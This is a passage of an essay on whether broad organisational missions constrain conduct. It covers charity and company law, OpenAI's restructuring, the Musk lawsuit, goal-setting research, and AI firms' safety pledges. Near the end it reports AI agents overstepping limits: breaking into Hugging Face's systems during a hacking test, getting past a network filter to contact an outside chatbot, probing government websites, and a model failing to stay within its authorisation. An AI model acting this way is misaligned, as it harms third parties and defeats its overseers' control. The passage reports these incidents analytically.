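"Benefit all of humanity" has the same weakness as "raise the standard of life", so a New Zealand official would probably ask for something narrower. American law allows broader wording if other clauses in the founding documents confine a nonprofit to charitable purposes and forbid private gain. In both countries the test excludes private purposes but lets a charity choose among public ones. The health charity's trustees could spend its money on nurses or on a scanner for a public hospital, and no judge would decide for them which relieves more suffering.

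### Who can complain

In England and in most American states, the attorney general enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf. A member of the public who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose usually cannot sue, partly because judges fear that charities would spend their donations on lawyers. Researchers at Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute surveyed the American states in 2016 and found fewer than 400 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing charities in total. With so few staff, an attorney general will probably concentrate on cases such as theft, where the breach is easy to prove, rather than disputes about what a mission means.

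Attorneys general do intervene when a charity wants to change how it uses a large sum. The charity may then need consent from the attorney general or a court, and it has to explain the plan to someone who did not choose it.

### When a purpose fails

Courts can rewrite a charitable purpose that has become impossible to carry out, under a doctrine called cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"). Francis Jackson of Boston left $10,000 to persuade Americans to end slavery, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before his trustees had spent the money. In *Jackson v Phillips* (1867), the highest court of Massachusetts approved a scheme to spend the money on educating freed slaves instead.

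Traditionally, trustees who wanted to change a charitable gift's purpose had to show that the old one had become impossible, impracticable or illegal, even if a new one would do more good. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. The gift was worth around $10 million when she died and more than $300 million a decade later. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 a court refused it because there were still useful things to do in Marin.

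The judge asked whether the original commitment had lost its point, not whether a more attractive option had come along, which is roughly what Holton would ask about a resolution. The judge also had nothing to gain from the change. Anyone who wants to help as many people as possible may still find the result perverse.

A charity that exists to relieve suffering rarely faces the cy-près test, because its purpose will never become impossible. The doctrine therefore mostly restrains successors whose founders left them a specific purpose.

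Judges can sometimes find a definite purpose in a charity's history even when its documents contain broad language. The Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles was a nonprofit corporation whose articles mentioned running a hospital but also spoke of Christian charity among the sick. Its directors planned to lease out the building and use the rent to open clinics in poor neighbourhoods. In 1977 a California appeal court stopped them. The corporation had run a hospital and presented itself to the public as one, so the court held that the directors could not abandon the hospital for clinics, however charitable the clinics were.

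### How companies escaped their objects

English companies in the nineteenth century had to list their objects, meaning the kinds of business they existed to do, in a public document. A contract outside the objects was void. The rule was supposed to let investors and lenders know what the company would do with their money.

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company made railway carriages, and its objects included the business of "mechanical engineers, and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium and engaged a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and when Riche sued, it argued that building railways was outside its objects. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords agreed, and held that the contract would have been void even if every shareholder had consented. The judges read "general contractors" together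 with "mechanical engineers", because on its own the phrase would have allowed contracts of every kind.

Shareholders could enforce the limit too. A company formed to make coffee from dates under a German patent failed to get the patent, so it bought a Swedish one and carried on making date coffee. Most shareholders were happy with this, but in 1882 two objected, and a court wound the company up because it could no longer do what it had been formed to do.

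Drafters responded by listing every business they could think of. Judges then treated the main business as the real object and the rest as ways of carrying it out, so drafters added a clause stating that each item was a separate object. A rubber company with about thirty listed objects took shares in a Cuban oil company, and in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords reluctantly allowed it. Lord Wrenbury complained that such documents were now meant to "bury beneath a mass of words" what a company really intended to do.

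In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), a housebuilder claimed a £20,000 fee for introducing another developer to a financier. The developer argued that arranging finance was outside the housebuilder's objects. But the objects included any business that the directors thought the company could carry on advantageously alongside its existing ones. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough.

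Company law eventually stopped requiring companies to limit their purposes. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's objects are unrestricted unless its constitution restricts them. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, has let companies state their purpose as "any lawful act or activity" since 1967.

Objects clauses became broad because narrow ones had begun to stop people from doing things. The founders who paid the drafters wanted freedom, and did not know what business would be profitable in ten years. Outsiders also had little reason to defend narrow objects. Riche lost his contract because of them, and lenders much preferred companies that could not use their objects to avoid repaying a loan. Investors who wanted a limit could still bargain for one, but few did.

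The housebuilder's clause gave the company's directors about as much discretion as Cracherode gave the bishop, but judges accepted that discretion only in the company's case and rejected it for a trust. One good reason for the difference is that shareholders can usually dismiss directors who use their discretion badly, whereas a charity has no owners who could do the same.

### Public benefit corporations

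A public benefit corporation is meant to combine the two. It has shareholders and may make as much profit as it can, but it also has a public purpose. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Under section 362 of its corporation law, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Section 365 then requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the benefit it has named.

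The statute does not assign weights to the three. A director's decision about the balance satisfies her duties if it is informed, she has no conflicting interest in it, and it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That is almost as lenient as letting the AI company rely on any reasonable reading of its mission. If one sensible person would sign the exclusive contract, the directors may sign it. The conflict-of-interest requirement does more to protect the purpose, although owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict.

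Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. Under section 367, they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, at a valuation of about $500 billion, 2 per cent of it was worth about $10 billion. Few people can afford a stake that large, though a stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million. Employees, customers and the public cannot sue, and under section 365 the directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

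*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported in May 2025 that legal scholars could not find one case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit. Directors may have mostly kept to their companies' purposes, or shareholders may rarely sue to make a company earn less. Delaware's public benefit corporation was only twelve years old at the time, but the absence of cases leaves directors with little idea of where the legal limit lies.

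### Accountable to everyone

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in "The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance" (2020) that such duties make directors less accountable. Directors who must serve shareholders, workers, customers and communities at once can answer a complaint from any of these groups by citing the interests of another. Shareholders lose some of their power over managers and no other group gains it, so managers are free to favour themselves. Legislators may also conclude from the promise to serve every group that they need not pass laws to protect workers or the environment.

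In August 2019, 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, signed a statement committing themselves to delivering value to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted the signatories' companies to find out who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, only one said its board of directors had approved it. A real change of purpose would normally go to the board, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the executives did not expect to change much. The executives may also have thought they were describing what they already did.

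They and Kobi Kastiel then studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider stakeholders when deciding whether to sell. The directors obtained higher prices for shareholders and often payments or jobs for executives, but they rarely bargained for limits on the buyer's freedom to dismiss workers. This is better evidence than the survey because the directors could have spent some of the buyer's money on other stakeholders and mostly chose not to.

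Those laws allowed directors to consider workers' interests but did not require them to, and they gave workers no power, so the study is weaker evidence about companies with a binding purpose. Colin Mayer, an Oxford economist, replied that a company which adopts a definite purpose and measures its performance against it can be more accountable than one that merely lists its stakeholders. Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk found that companies produced more patents after their states passed these laws, so permission alone may have had some effect, though not necessarily one that helped workers.

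"Maximise long-term shareholder value" is also a loose standard, as defenders of wider duties can point out. A chief executive can justify a pay rise, a pay cut or a new headquarters as good for the long term, and American judges seldom question her. But shareholders can judge her results by the share price and vote her out. When a company says it has put humanity's interests first, humanity has no such measure or vote unless someone creates one.

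### OpenAI's terms of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set several conditions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) puts the Foundation's share of the corporation at 26 per cent, Microsoft's at 27 per cent and that of other investors and employees at 47 per cent.

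The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company has the same mission as the Foundation. Unlike directors of ordinary public benefit corporations, the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to meet regularly with the attorneys general and to notify them of changes that might weaken their oversight.

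Before the restructuring, the mission had priority over profit in every decision, not only those about safety. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes the for-profit business's operating agreement, under which its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

| Structure | Safety and security decisions | Other decisions |
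|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier operating agreement | Mission before profit | Mission before profit |
| An ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation | Directors balance | Directors balance |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Directors consider only the mission | Directors balance |

There is some evidence that giving the mission priority over profit cost OpenAI money. In May 2025 its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its governance. If so, OpenAI would have found it easier to raise capital without that priority. But the lawyers were arguing for a change at the time, and Bloomberg had reported that investors wanted more of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round than was available. A coalition called Not for Private Gain wanted the new company's certificate to put the mission above profit. OpenAI agreed to this for safety and security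 matters, but dropped the mission's priority for everything else.

The safety rule works like Raz's exclusionary reasons, because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing certain considerations at all. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes helps people to make weapons, and a delay would cost $2 billion in sales. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh the lost sales against the danger, but a director of OpenAI may not. She may still argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that the sales would pay for safety research, because those are arguments about the mission.

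Directors can also disagree about what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a dangerous model clearly does, and signing a military contract probably does. But an executive might call buying a data centre or setting a subscription price purely commercial, which would let the directors balance the mission against profit. Whoever classifies a decision therefore has a lot of influence over its outcome.

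The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company is otherwise entitled to go ahead. The committee can act without proof that the release harms humanity, so this power is easier to use than a lawsuit. But it depends on four part-time directors being willing to stop a product worth billions. The Foundation's board also supervises the company, yet when the restructuring took effect, all but one of its members sat on the company's board too.

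The attorneys general can enforce the terms without relying on those directors. They already had authority over the nonprofit, and now they also have written terms to cite. If OpenAI changed its structure without giving the agreed notice, they could prove a breach without having to decide what benefits humanity. Proving that a director had secretly considered profit would be much harder.

### Musk v. OpenAI

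Elon Musk's August 2024 lawsuit looked likely to produce the first judgment on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it by turning the organisation into a closed, for-profit business. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them. All the defendants denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI's lawyers said Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

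In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her view that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". But she thought the public interest was important enough to justify an early trial.

OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to sue, and that he had given the money only for OpenAI's general purposes. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated 15 January 2026, she held that a donor may sue to enforce the terms of his own gift. California judges had already let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to properly fill a heart surgery professorship he had funded.

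The judge distinguished between gifts to a charity for its general purposes, which do not create a charitable trust, and gifts for a specific purpose, such as medical research, which do. A specific purpose can still be broad, and it can be something the charity already does, such as medical research at a teaching hospital. Musk relied on two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit, rather than on the purpose of benefiting humanity. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial, and did not decide whether he had attached those conditions.

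Some of the evidence shows why he chose those conditions. In November 2017, after Musk had heard assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to it. He wrote that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman could see exactly what would make that promise false, which he probably could not have done for a promise to benefit humanity.

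Before the trial opened in April 2026, Musk narrowed his case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

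The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, they had to consider timing first and skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if a claim was too late. They never reached the questions of whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched. Musk is therefore wrong to treat the result as a technicality that leaves his accusation proved, and OpenAI cannot cite it as a finding that it kept to its mission.

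The time limit is a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually, because the evidence of a breach gets stronger as the time for suing runs out. In Musk's case against OpenAI, the cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known how far it had gone until its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had suspected a swindle in 2017 and received the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that investors' profits were capped and the nonprofit was still in charge.

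Murray and Andhov conclude that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case and does not compete with OpenAI. But he agreed to the restructuring, so he would probably need evidence that OpenAI had broken the terms.

Musk's lawyer announced an appeal on the day of the verdict, but had not filed one by mid-August 2026, according to Mondaq's review. Musk's other claims, mainly about competition, were still before the judge, and he had asked her to enter a separate final judgment so that he could appeal without waiting for them. She had not done so, and on 1 July she had appointed a mediator for the dispute. xAI has an appeal before the Ninth Circuit, but it concerns trade secrets, not the mission.

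A law professor told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so if Musk appeals, the judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. They would probably consider only when Musk should have realised what was happening. If he won a new trial, he would first have to prove that he gave his money on condition that OpenAI stayed open and nonprofit. The court could decide the whole case on those two conditions without ruling on what benefits humanity.

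## Do narrower goals and commitments bind better?

A court could check the two narrow promises Musk relied on more easily than it could check OpenAI's mission. Organisations might therefore be able to make a broad mission bind by backing it with something narrower, such as a target, a rule or a promise to stop under stated conditions.

### Clearer missions and better results

Most research on mission statements examines whether they improve performance. Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011), in *Looking for the value of mission statements*, combined the results of twenty years of studies. They found a small positive relation between mission statements and financial performance, but its size ranged from 0.08 to 0.41 across groups of studies, depending on the measures used. If these figures are correlations, as is usual in such work, mission statements account for between less than 1 per cent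 and about 17 per cent of the differences in performance. Rice Business' *Mission statements do nothing for corporate financial performance, research shows* describes a review by two marketing professors who put the correlation at zero.

Having a mission statement may matter less than what an organisation does with it. *Does Mission Matter?* (Bart and Baetz, 1994) studied 136 large Canadian organisations and concluded that mission statements in themselves may be of little value. *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance*, a later study by Bart of 83 large Canadian and American organisations, found better employee behaviour where people were committed to the mission and where the organisation had aligned its policies and procedures with it. Better behaviour was associated with better financial results.

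Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, compared the ambiguity of agencies' goals with employees' answers to a 2000 government survey on managers' effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. Agencies scored worse on all four when their goals left more leeway in how to turn them into instructions or how to judge progress. Unclear priorities also went with less effective managers. Chun and Rainey also measured how hard each agency's mission was to understand, but their main findings include no link between that and performance. Having definite goals under a mission may therefore matter more than how the mission is worded.

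*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) found a similar result for companies. It used survey answers from 456,666 employees of 429 listed American companies over six years, and measured purpose by agreement with statements such as "My work has special meaning". A strong sense of purpose alone had no relation to financial performance, but companies did better if their employees also reported clear direction from management. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of companies on purpose and clear direction combined was associated with a return on assets about 3.8 percentage points higher.

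Success may have caused some of that clarity, since employees of a profitable company have good reason to think its managers know where they are going. When Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for each company's earlier return on assets, the link between clarity and current returns disappeared for companies as a whole. It remained for professional staff, as did a link with companies' market value. They found no link for senior executives, who usually know most about how a company is doing, and took this as a sign that good results were not simply making people feel purposeful.

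Chun and Rainey's study of federal agencies has the same problem. An agency that pays pensions can easily set clear goals and satisfy the public, while an agency that conducts diplomacy may struggle with both. Chun and Rainey controlled for many differences between agencies, but they could not randomly assign clear goals to some and vague goals to others.

Improving a firm's performance is also different from constraining its decisions. Gartenberg and colleagues mention CVS, an American pharmacy chain that stopped selling cigarettes, a business worth billions of dollars, to show its commitment to promoting health. The purpose constrained CVS because the company gave up sales it would otherwise have made, but a researcher looking only at revenue would have counted this as a failure. *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort, and Firm Financial Performance*, a theoretical paper on the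 mixed evidence, calls it puzzling that pursuing a purpose could raise profits, since every firm would pursue one if doing so cost nothing.

### Why specific targets raise effort

The evidence is better for individuals, because psychologists can assign goals to them at random. In 2002 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of this research. In the meta-analyses they cited, people given specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means the average person with such a goal did better than roughly 66 to 79 per cent of the people told to do their best.

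In a 1970s study, Latham and a colleague followed 36 logging-truck drivers who had been loading their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal weight limit. The company set a target of 94 per cent and offered no extra pay for reaching it. Within months the loads rose to about 90 per cent. The study had no control group, but the increase was large and lasted.

Locke and Latham explain that "do your best" has no outside reference point, so people decide for themselves what their best is, and many levels of effort qualify. "Benefit all of humanity" leaves a company in much the same position. But Locke and Latham also found that a hard target can make people do worse on a complex, unfamiliar task, because they need to concentrate on learning how to do it. This may apply more to making AGI safe, which no company has done before, than to loading a truck, which the drivers already knew how to do.

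### When people aim only at the target

In "Goals Gone Wild" (2009), Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that management scholars had recommended specific goals too freely. People with a narrow goal may neglect whatever it leaves out, take bigger risks, or cheat. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears told its car mechanics in the early 1990s to bring in $147 of sales an hour. Mechanics overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs.

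Ordóñez and colleagues also had evidence from a 2004 experiment in which participants made words from sets of letters and checked their own answers. Those given a specific target overstated their scores more often than those told to do their best, especially when they had just missed the target.

Locke and Latham replied angrily that their critics relied on anecdotes and blamed goals for scandals that had other causes. They added that they had warned of many of these dangers themselves, and that no organisation can do without goals. They were right that a list of scandals cannot show how often targets go wrong, since few people write case studies about targets that worked, but the experiment with words is harder to dismiss.

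The American bank Wells Fargo said its broad purpose was to satisfy customers' financial needs and help them succeed financially. It also had a narrow target of eight products per household, and pressed branch staff to sell more. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, liked to explain the number by saying that eight rhymed with "great". In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank first estimated that there were about two million such accounts, and later raised this to as many as 3.5 million.

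An account that a customer does not know about cannot satisfy her financial needs, so the bank's broad purpose ruled out such accounts about as clearly as a broad purpose can. The bank also had rules against opening them, and over five years it dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking those rules. But managers checked sales constantly, and an employee who missed her target could lose her job. The bank dropped its product sales targets only in October 2016, after it was fined.

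Locke and Latham could say that Wells Fargo chose a bad target. If it had counted only accounts that customers were still using a year later, employees would have had much less reason to open fake ones. But they might then have pressed customers to keep accounts they did not need. The bank could also have kept the target and had people with nothing to gain from sales phone a sample of customers. Its rule requiring consent was narrow enough, but the managers who could have enforced it benefited from the sales.

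The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another danger of narrow goals, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and she starts to think in terms of the simplified version instead. For example, a woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy, and ends up caring about her step count even when her knees hurt. Wells Fargo's employees presumably knew that fake accounts helped nobody, whereas a person whose values have been captured stops noticing that anything is missing.

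Nguyen thinks this is likely to happen in large institutions because their measures must make sense to people without shared background knowledge. Suppose the health charity's trustees decide to count the days of relief their nurses provide. An auditor can check the number, but a nurse who sits with a man for the last two hours of his life adds almost nothing to it. If the nurses come to judge their work by that number, they will avoid such patients and feel that they are doing well. The trustees would have made their goal testable but lost part of what "relieve suffering" meant to them.

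A target to achieve more of something may lead people to sacrifice other values to reach it. A limit, such as a rule against opening an account without the customer's signature, excludes one kind of action and leaves the broad purpose to guide everything else. People can evade a limit, but neglecting their other duties does not usually help them comply with it. An organisation that wants its mission to restrain it is probably safer with a few limits than with a number to maximise.

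### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of AI capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company would need at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

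The policy seems to have influenced what Anthropic did. Announcing the policy's latest revision, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and some companies built similar filters, but Anthropic attributes part of this to its own example.

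The policy was also specific enough for Anthropic to identify small breaches. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy revisions page that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. A failure to benefit humanity could not be identified so precisely. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that hurrying made the tests worse.

Another revision is harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security standard. The standard had required it to defend against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic reached this conclusion when the standard was about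 to constrain it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved its most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

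Stopping alone might well achieve little, and could make things worse if the company that stopped was the most careful. But this argument depends on a forecast of what competitors would do, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The argument also resembles the invented executive's claim that a trusted developer must stay ahead. Anthropic had made a definite promise, then set it aside based on a judgement about what would be best for the world. A broad purpose can therefore weaken a narrow commitment by supplying a reason to abandon it whenever keeping it becomes difficult.

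Anthropic's two further reasons were that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules, and that the company's own thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Better evidence would have to come from laboratory trials with human participants, but more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended.

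The timing makes the ambiguity matter more. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It still published a report on those risks for that model, so it had not avoided all the work.

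Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also describe an escape clause in the earlier policy. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Anthropic had therefore foreseen its main reason for revising the policy. By Holton's standard, that makes the revision look less like giving in to temptation, but it also means Anthropic could have kept the promise and waited to see whether the clause applied.

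People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from Homer's Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes held because the crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's piece, one reader recalled Anthropic employees using the same image more than a dozen times. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

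Anthropic retained a promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has stronger protections than it does. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival applies when the rival is ahead, while Anthropic's applies when Anthropic is ahead. If the two companies are level, neither promise clearly requires anything.

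Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will not keep. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard and that it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. But Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and assesses its own progress. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July the policy was at version 3.4.

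### Google's promise about weapons

Google's promise lasted longer and was simpler. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

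Some evidence suggests that this promise constrained Google. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said that it lacked some required certifications, so it might have lost anyway. In 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees used the principles to object to the company's military contracts. Without the principles, they would have had to argue about how AI benefits the world.

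Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Instead of a list of exclusions, Google now has a promise to proceed where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Similarly, OpenAI's directors now weigh the mission against profit, except on safety matters.

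Google's mission, to organise the world's information, was the same in 2018 and in 2025, so it cannot explain either decision. Pressure from employees explains the 2018 decision well. By 2025 Google's competitors were selling AI to the military, and its employees had less power to stop it from doing the same. That July Google won a Pentagon contract for AI worth up to $200 million. The old list did not forbid all military work, so it might have allowed the contract, but Google no longer had to explain how the contract complied.

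### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work several times, although it had not made a general promise to do so. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

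The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would suspend all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

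A written standard probably influenced the decisions in August. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, was at that level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began to release the model, limiting the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The standard seems to have affected how OpenAI released Astra, but OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

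It is less clear that a standard led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI ran tests and acted on the results, but the press reports mention no score the model had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set a pass mark beforehand or judged the results bad after seeing them.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. In September, a US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful too, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decisions. But shelving a model costs a great deal when competitors are still releasing theirs, and employees who believe in the mission may have made OpenAI more willing to accept that cost. Minutes or internal messages from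 before the July attack would help show whether employees had this influence.

Anthropic promised to pause but removed the promise before it had to keep it, while OpenAI paused after making, at most, part of such a promise. A specific promise is therefore neither sufficient for restraint nor always necessary. The companies may have acted differently because OpenAI was responding to a break-in with a victim, while Anthropic was responding to ambiguous test results. But a promise made in advance is meant to stop a company before anyone is hurt, so OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop because of a forecast of harm.

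### When it is cheaper to rewrite a promise

A simple model with invented numbers shows why companies so often revise narrow promises. Suppose a company has promised to delay a product, and the delay would cost it $200 million. If the public caught it breaking the promise, it would lose $1 billion in trade and reputation. With a vague promise, the chance of anyone proving a breach is 10 per cent, so breaking it costs $100 million on average, less than the delay would, and a company that considers only costs will break it.

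A more specific promise might raise the chance of proving a breach to 50 per cent. Breaking it would then cost $500 million on average, so the company would prefer to delay. But if it could rewrite the promise first, at a cost of $50 million in bad publicity, it would do that instead. In general, the promise holds only if keeping it costs less than either breaking or rewriting it. Precise wording makes a breach more expensive but may have little effect on the cost of rewriting the promise.

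Openly revising a commitment is still better than secretly breaking it, because employees, customers and governments learn that they can no longer rely on it. But an organisation needs more than precise wording to make a commitment hold.

### Deciding what counts in advance

The health charity's director would have found the scanner harder to justify if the trustees had agreed beforehand what counted as relief. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did not discriminate when they chose their hiring criteria first, and Ebersole's results also favoured choosing standards before seeing the evidence. But these experiments tested individuals, and the original was small.

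Medical research offers some evidence on whether narrow commitments bind institutions. Since about 2000, researchers running large American clinical trials have had to register in advance which outcome will count as success. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, and afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Better existing treatments may explain part of the fall, but the freedom to choose an outcome after seeing the results probably explains some of the earlier successes.

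### Naming a trigger

Psychologists have good evidence that people are more likely to act on a plan if they attach it to a specific situation, such as taking a pill after breakfast. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. But these plans mainly help people who want to act and would otherwise forget or delay, so the finding may not apply to a company's promise to pause, which the company would not forget.

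For companies, the value of a trigger is that outsiders can see when it has been met. Anthropic's three-month deadline worked well in this respect, but its capability thresholds did not. A company could use a trigger that is easier to observe, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a break-in by one of its agents. Such measures are only loosely related to danger, so the company might pause for a harmless model and continue with a dangerous one. Nguyen's worry about simple measures therefore applies to limits too. An observable trigger would plausibly make a pause more likely, but there is no evidence of this yet in the AI companies' records.

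### Giving the judgment to someone else

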